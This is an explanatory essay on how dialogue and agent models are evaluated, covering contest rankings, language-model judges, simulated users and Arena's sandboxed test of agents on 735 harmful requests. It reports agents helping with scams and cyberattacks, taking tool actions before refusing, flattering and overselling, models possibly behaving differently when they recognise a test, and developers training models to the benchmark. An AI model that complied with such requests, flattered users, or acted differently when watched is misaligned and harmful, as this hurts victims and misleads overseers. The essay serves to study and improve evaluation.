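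Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose the winner instead. Their ratings disagreed with the automatic scores the organisers had used to pick the finalists. The team Hugging Face had come first on all three automatic measures, but the workers preferred the bot Lost in Conversation, by 3.11 to 2.68 on a four-point scale. Across the six finalists, the automatic and human rankings had a correlation of about −0.31. With so few systems this could easily be chance, and the organisers had already cut the entries with the worst automatic scores.

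After rereading some of the conversations, the organisers concluded that Hugging Face's bot probably lost because it asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a word like "what" or "who", compared with 12 for human speakers. The automatic measures scored each reply separately, so a bot could score well on them even if it asked too many questions in a row.

One of those measures, the word overlap between a bot's reply and a real person's, was so crude that a bot could have outscored every entrant on it by always answering "i am you to do and your is like". The organisers discovered this during the contest.

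Paid raters cause problems too. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) notes that ConvAI2's workers tended to produce very short conversations, and describes a quality check that prevents this. The check includes a chatbot deliberately damaged to give random or distorted replies. A rater who scores it as highly as a normal one probably isn't paying attention.

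In DSTC9, a dialogue contest that ended in 2020, volunteers talked to the systems, and paid raters then read the conversations and gave the scores that decided the ranking. The organisers found volunteers by advertising on Facebook, and each volunteer talked to a randomly chosen system without knowing which one it was. According to *The DialPort tools* (2022), the advertising cost $2,500, or less than $1 per usable conversation.

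Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* that the average length of a system's conversations correlated at 0.94 with the raters' ranking. They argue that length is a good sign of quality because unpaid users leave when they lose interest. That was probably true in this contest, although the raters could see how long each conversation had lasted, which may have influenced them. The organisers also didn't rank entrants on length, so the correlation is weak evidence that length would still indicate quality once developers train chatbots to prolong conversations, as Chai Research did.

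An automatic metric called FED did worse, with a correlation of 0.49. Much of the shortfall comes from one system, which FED ranked second and the raters ranked tenth. Without that system, the correlation would have been about 0.75. With only 11 systems, an offline test's apparent quality is likely to depend heavily on which systems are included.

The contest also had a purely offline track, in which paid raters judged single replies to fixed conversations. The same team's two systems came top in both tracks, so in this case the offline test would have picked the same winners as the live one. But it separated them from the others much less clearly. The best 28 of its 33 entries were within 0.2 points of one another on a five-point scale, while the 11 systems in the live track were spread over 0.55 points. Mehri and colleagues take the wider spread as evidence that live conversation is a better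 test. That is only partly convincing, because the two tracks had different entrants and a noisier test can also spread scores out.

### Automatic judges

Offline tests have improved a lot since these contests. In DSTC9's offline track, the three automatic metrics correlated with the human ranking at only 0.22 to 0.35. Two of them compared each answer with one a person had written, so they penalised good answers that used different words. Developers now usually use a language model to pick the better answer.

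ArenaHard, the test that Singh and colleagues used on their fine-tuned models, works this way. Its developers reported in 2024 that its ranking correlated 98.6% with the ranking based on human votes, and they released a version with newer prompts in 2025.

This is a large improvement on word overlap, and it makes ArenaHard a sensible way to roughly rank a new model. A developer choosing among 50 models could rule out most of them in an afternoon without involving any users. But the correlation is much weaker evidence that the test can identify the better of two versions of one model that differ only in alignment method.

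Suppose the true scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points, and an automatic judge's estimates are typically off by 30. The correlation between the true and estimated scores is then

150/√(150² + 30²) ≈ 0.98

If the same judge scores two versions of a model whose true scores differ by 10 points, the errors in the two estimates combine to about 42 points (30 × √2), so the judge picks the better version only about 59% of the time. If it ranks ten leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, its correlation with the true scores falls to 0.16. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases. The 0.98 correlation came from including models so different that almost any reasonable test could have ranked them.

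DSTC9 had the same problem on a small scale. The overall correlation was 0.94, but ranking by conversation length reversed the order of the systems that raters placed third, fourth and fifth. Among the top five systems, the correlation was 0.5.

The example may be too pessimistic about comparisons between two versions of one model. A judge's bias toward long answers cancels out if both versions write equally long ones, but a bias still matters if the alignment method changes the trait it concerns. For instance, a method that makes a model less flattering could lose points with a judge that favors flattery, and with human voters too. The judge and the voters would then agree, but both would be wrong about which version serves people better.

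Judges also have biases that voters don't, such as favoring their own answers, which Arena measured. And a developer can train a model to do well on the test, as Singh and colleagues did with Arena data.

A better way to validate a judge would be to collect pairs of versions that differ only in training method, let users vote on each pair, and count how often the judge picks the users' winner. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 9,500 votes per pair, so 50 pairs would take about 475,000. That is too many for a university team to collect, but Arena has collected far more.

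### Simulated users

An automatic judge can compare answers to a fixed prompt, but it can't show what a person would have typed next. Developers use another language model to play the user and write that next message. Simulated users predate such models. The Spoken Dialog Challenge, for example, invited teams to enter simulated callers as well as bus information systems.

Simulated users allow experiments that would be unethical with real ones, such as those by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage drug use. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tests agents on tasks that include users with harmful aims, and uses both fixed rules and a language model to detect unsafe behaviour. In tasks that gave an opportunity for unsafe behaviour, its rate among seven models ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini.

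Those rates are far higher than the roughly 2% of public coding sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling. The two results are compatible because *OpenAgentSafety* counts only tasks chosen for their risk, while most live sessions give an agent little reason to misbehave. The simulated test is better for finding weaknesses, but its percentages don't predict how often an agent will misbehave in real work.

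A simulated user is also only as realistic as its designer's idea of users. Even the real people who called the Pittsburgh bus systems as researchers picked the wrong winner, because they called from better conditions and had no bus to catch. A simulated caller modelled on them would have repeated the mistake over thousands of calls, giving a wrong result with very small margins of error.

### Arena's test of dangerous requests

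On 3 December 2026, Arena published a ranking that combines live and offline testing of 15 open-weight models. Arena replayed real user requests where they could do no harm. 凤凰网科技 gives the details.

Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams or invasions of privacy. It gave each request to each model five times, for a total of about 55,000 runs. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access or real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether each agent had actually helped.

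On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even if the five repeats added no information, 735 requests would be enough to tell 3.6% from 8.4%.

Arena also found that models complied with 28.8% of requests, on average, in at least one of five runs. This rate can't be lower than the rate for a single run, and it would rise with more runs even if the model had no memory of earlier attempts. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's defences weaken when someone keeps asking, which is the conclusion 凤凰网科技 draws.

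The more interesting fact is how little it rose. If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, the chance of at least one in five would be

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The actual figure is about half that, so the risk must be concentrated in certain models and certain requests. Differences between models explain only part of the gap, because it also appears within a single model. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If its five runs per request were independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. It did so with 68.3% and refused the rest, nearly a third, all five times.

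When a model complied with a request at least once, it did so in an average of 2.6 of the five runs. If the runs had been independent, the average would have been about 1.3. This is fairly good news for developers, who can look for what the risky requests have in common. They could start with scams, since agents complied with 18.9% of scam requests, compared with 11.6% of cyberattack requests.

Testing each request only once would miss about half of the combinations of model and request that failed at least once in five runs. This matters because a criminal can try the same request again.

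Agents complied in 26.9% of the runs they began by using a tool and in 2.1% of the runs they began by writing something. Forcing agents to write first might make them safer, but they may also have written first because they were already going to refuse. Arena could test whether writing first makes them safer by requiring it of the same models in a random half of the runs.

In 29.5% of cases, an agent used a tool before it refused. A judge that looked only at the final answer would have counted these as clean refusals. If the agent only read a file, the later refusal may have prevented the harm, but if it sent an email, refusing afterward couldn't undo that.

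Arena calls the ranking a preview. It currently compares only open-weight models, but Arena says it will test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. As with the Alignment Index, a model could also score well by doing very little. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an offline index, published two days earlier, that addresses this by crediting models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index also tests whether refusals survive common tricks for getting round them, which is closer to what a determined person would do than sending the same words five times.

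### Rare dangers and repeatable tests

Arena's ranking shows why offline tests are better at measuring rare and dangerous behaviour. The 735 requests make up about 0.4% of the conversations they came from. If Arena had divided those 180,000 conversations evenly among 15 models and only observed the replies, each model would have received about 49 of the requests. A compliance rate of 15% would have had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing each model offline on all 735 requests reduces the margin to below 3 points and ensures that every model receives the same requests.

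Testing in a sandbox also avoids hurting anyone. In a live contest, a scam victim hasn't agreed to take part, so an organiser can't justify letting an agent write scam messages just to see whether it will.

Live results are also hard to repeat. Gebremeskel and de Vries ran the same four entries on NewsREEL in 2015 and 2016 without changing the code, and the copy of Recency that came third in 2015 came first in 2016. Because a live contest is always changing, a developer can't rely on it to tell whether this month's version of a system is safer than last month's.

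But a fixed test goes out of date. Arena could build its test set only because users had thought of the requests first. They will think of others now that Arena's agents can connect to email, so someone has to keep watching live use to find the new requests.

Live logs show how often a situation arises, and a replay shows what each model does in it, so the two results can be multiplied. If the 735 requests were all the dangerous ones in Arena's sample, then a model with a 15% compliance rate would help with something dangerous in about 0.06% of conversations, or 6 in 10,000. Neither test alone could have given as precise an estimate. The estimate would still be too low for a model whose reputation for complying attracts criminals.

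Replays work less well as conversations get longer. The user's second message in a recorded conversation responds to the original model's answer, so it may make no sense after a different one. Arena's ranking included no human follow-ups, so we can't use it to learn which models give in when someone argues with them.

Developers need to observe real people for long enough to measure slow effects on them, and no offline test is a good substitute. A simulated user programmed to say it is lonely can't become lonelier over a month of conversations. A sycophancy test could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before release, but it couldn't have shown what the flattery did to someone's marriage.

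### When a model knows it is in a test

Arena objects to fixed tests because models may recognise them, but the same objection applies to its sandbox. The lack of internet access is a strong clue, since an agent that cannot open a website might reasonably suspect that its environment is simulated.

We can't be sure whether this would raise or lower the measured compliance rate. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often to look safe, in which case the true rate would be higher than 15%. Or it might conclude that a scam in a sandbox has no victim and comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

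Arena is well placed to check this, because its requests came from conversations in which a model had already answered a real user. If that model is one of the 15 in the ranking, Arena could compare its original answer with its five answers in the sandbox. A model that refused 90% of the requests in the sandbox but only 70% of them live would rank better than it should. For a fair comparison, the model would need the same tools and instructions both times, and Arena would have to include both requests the model originally refused and requests it helped with.
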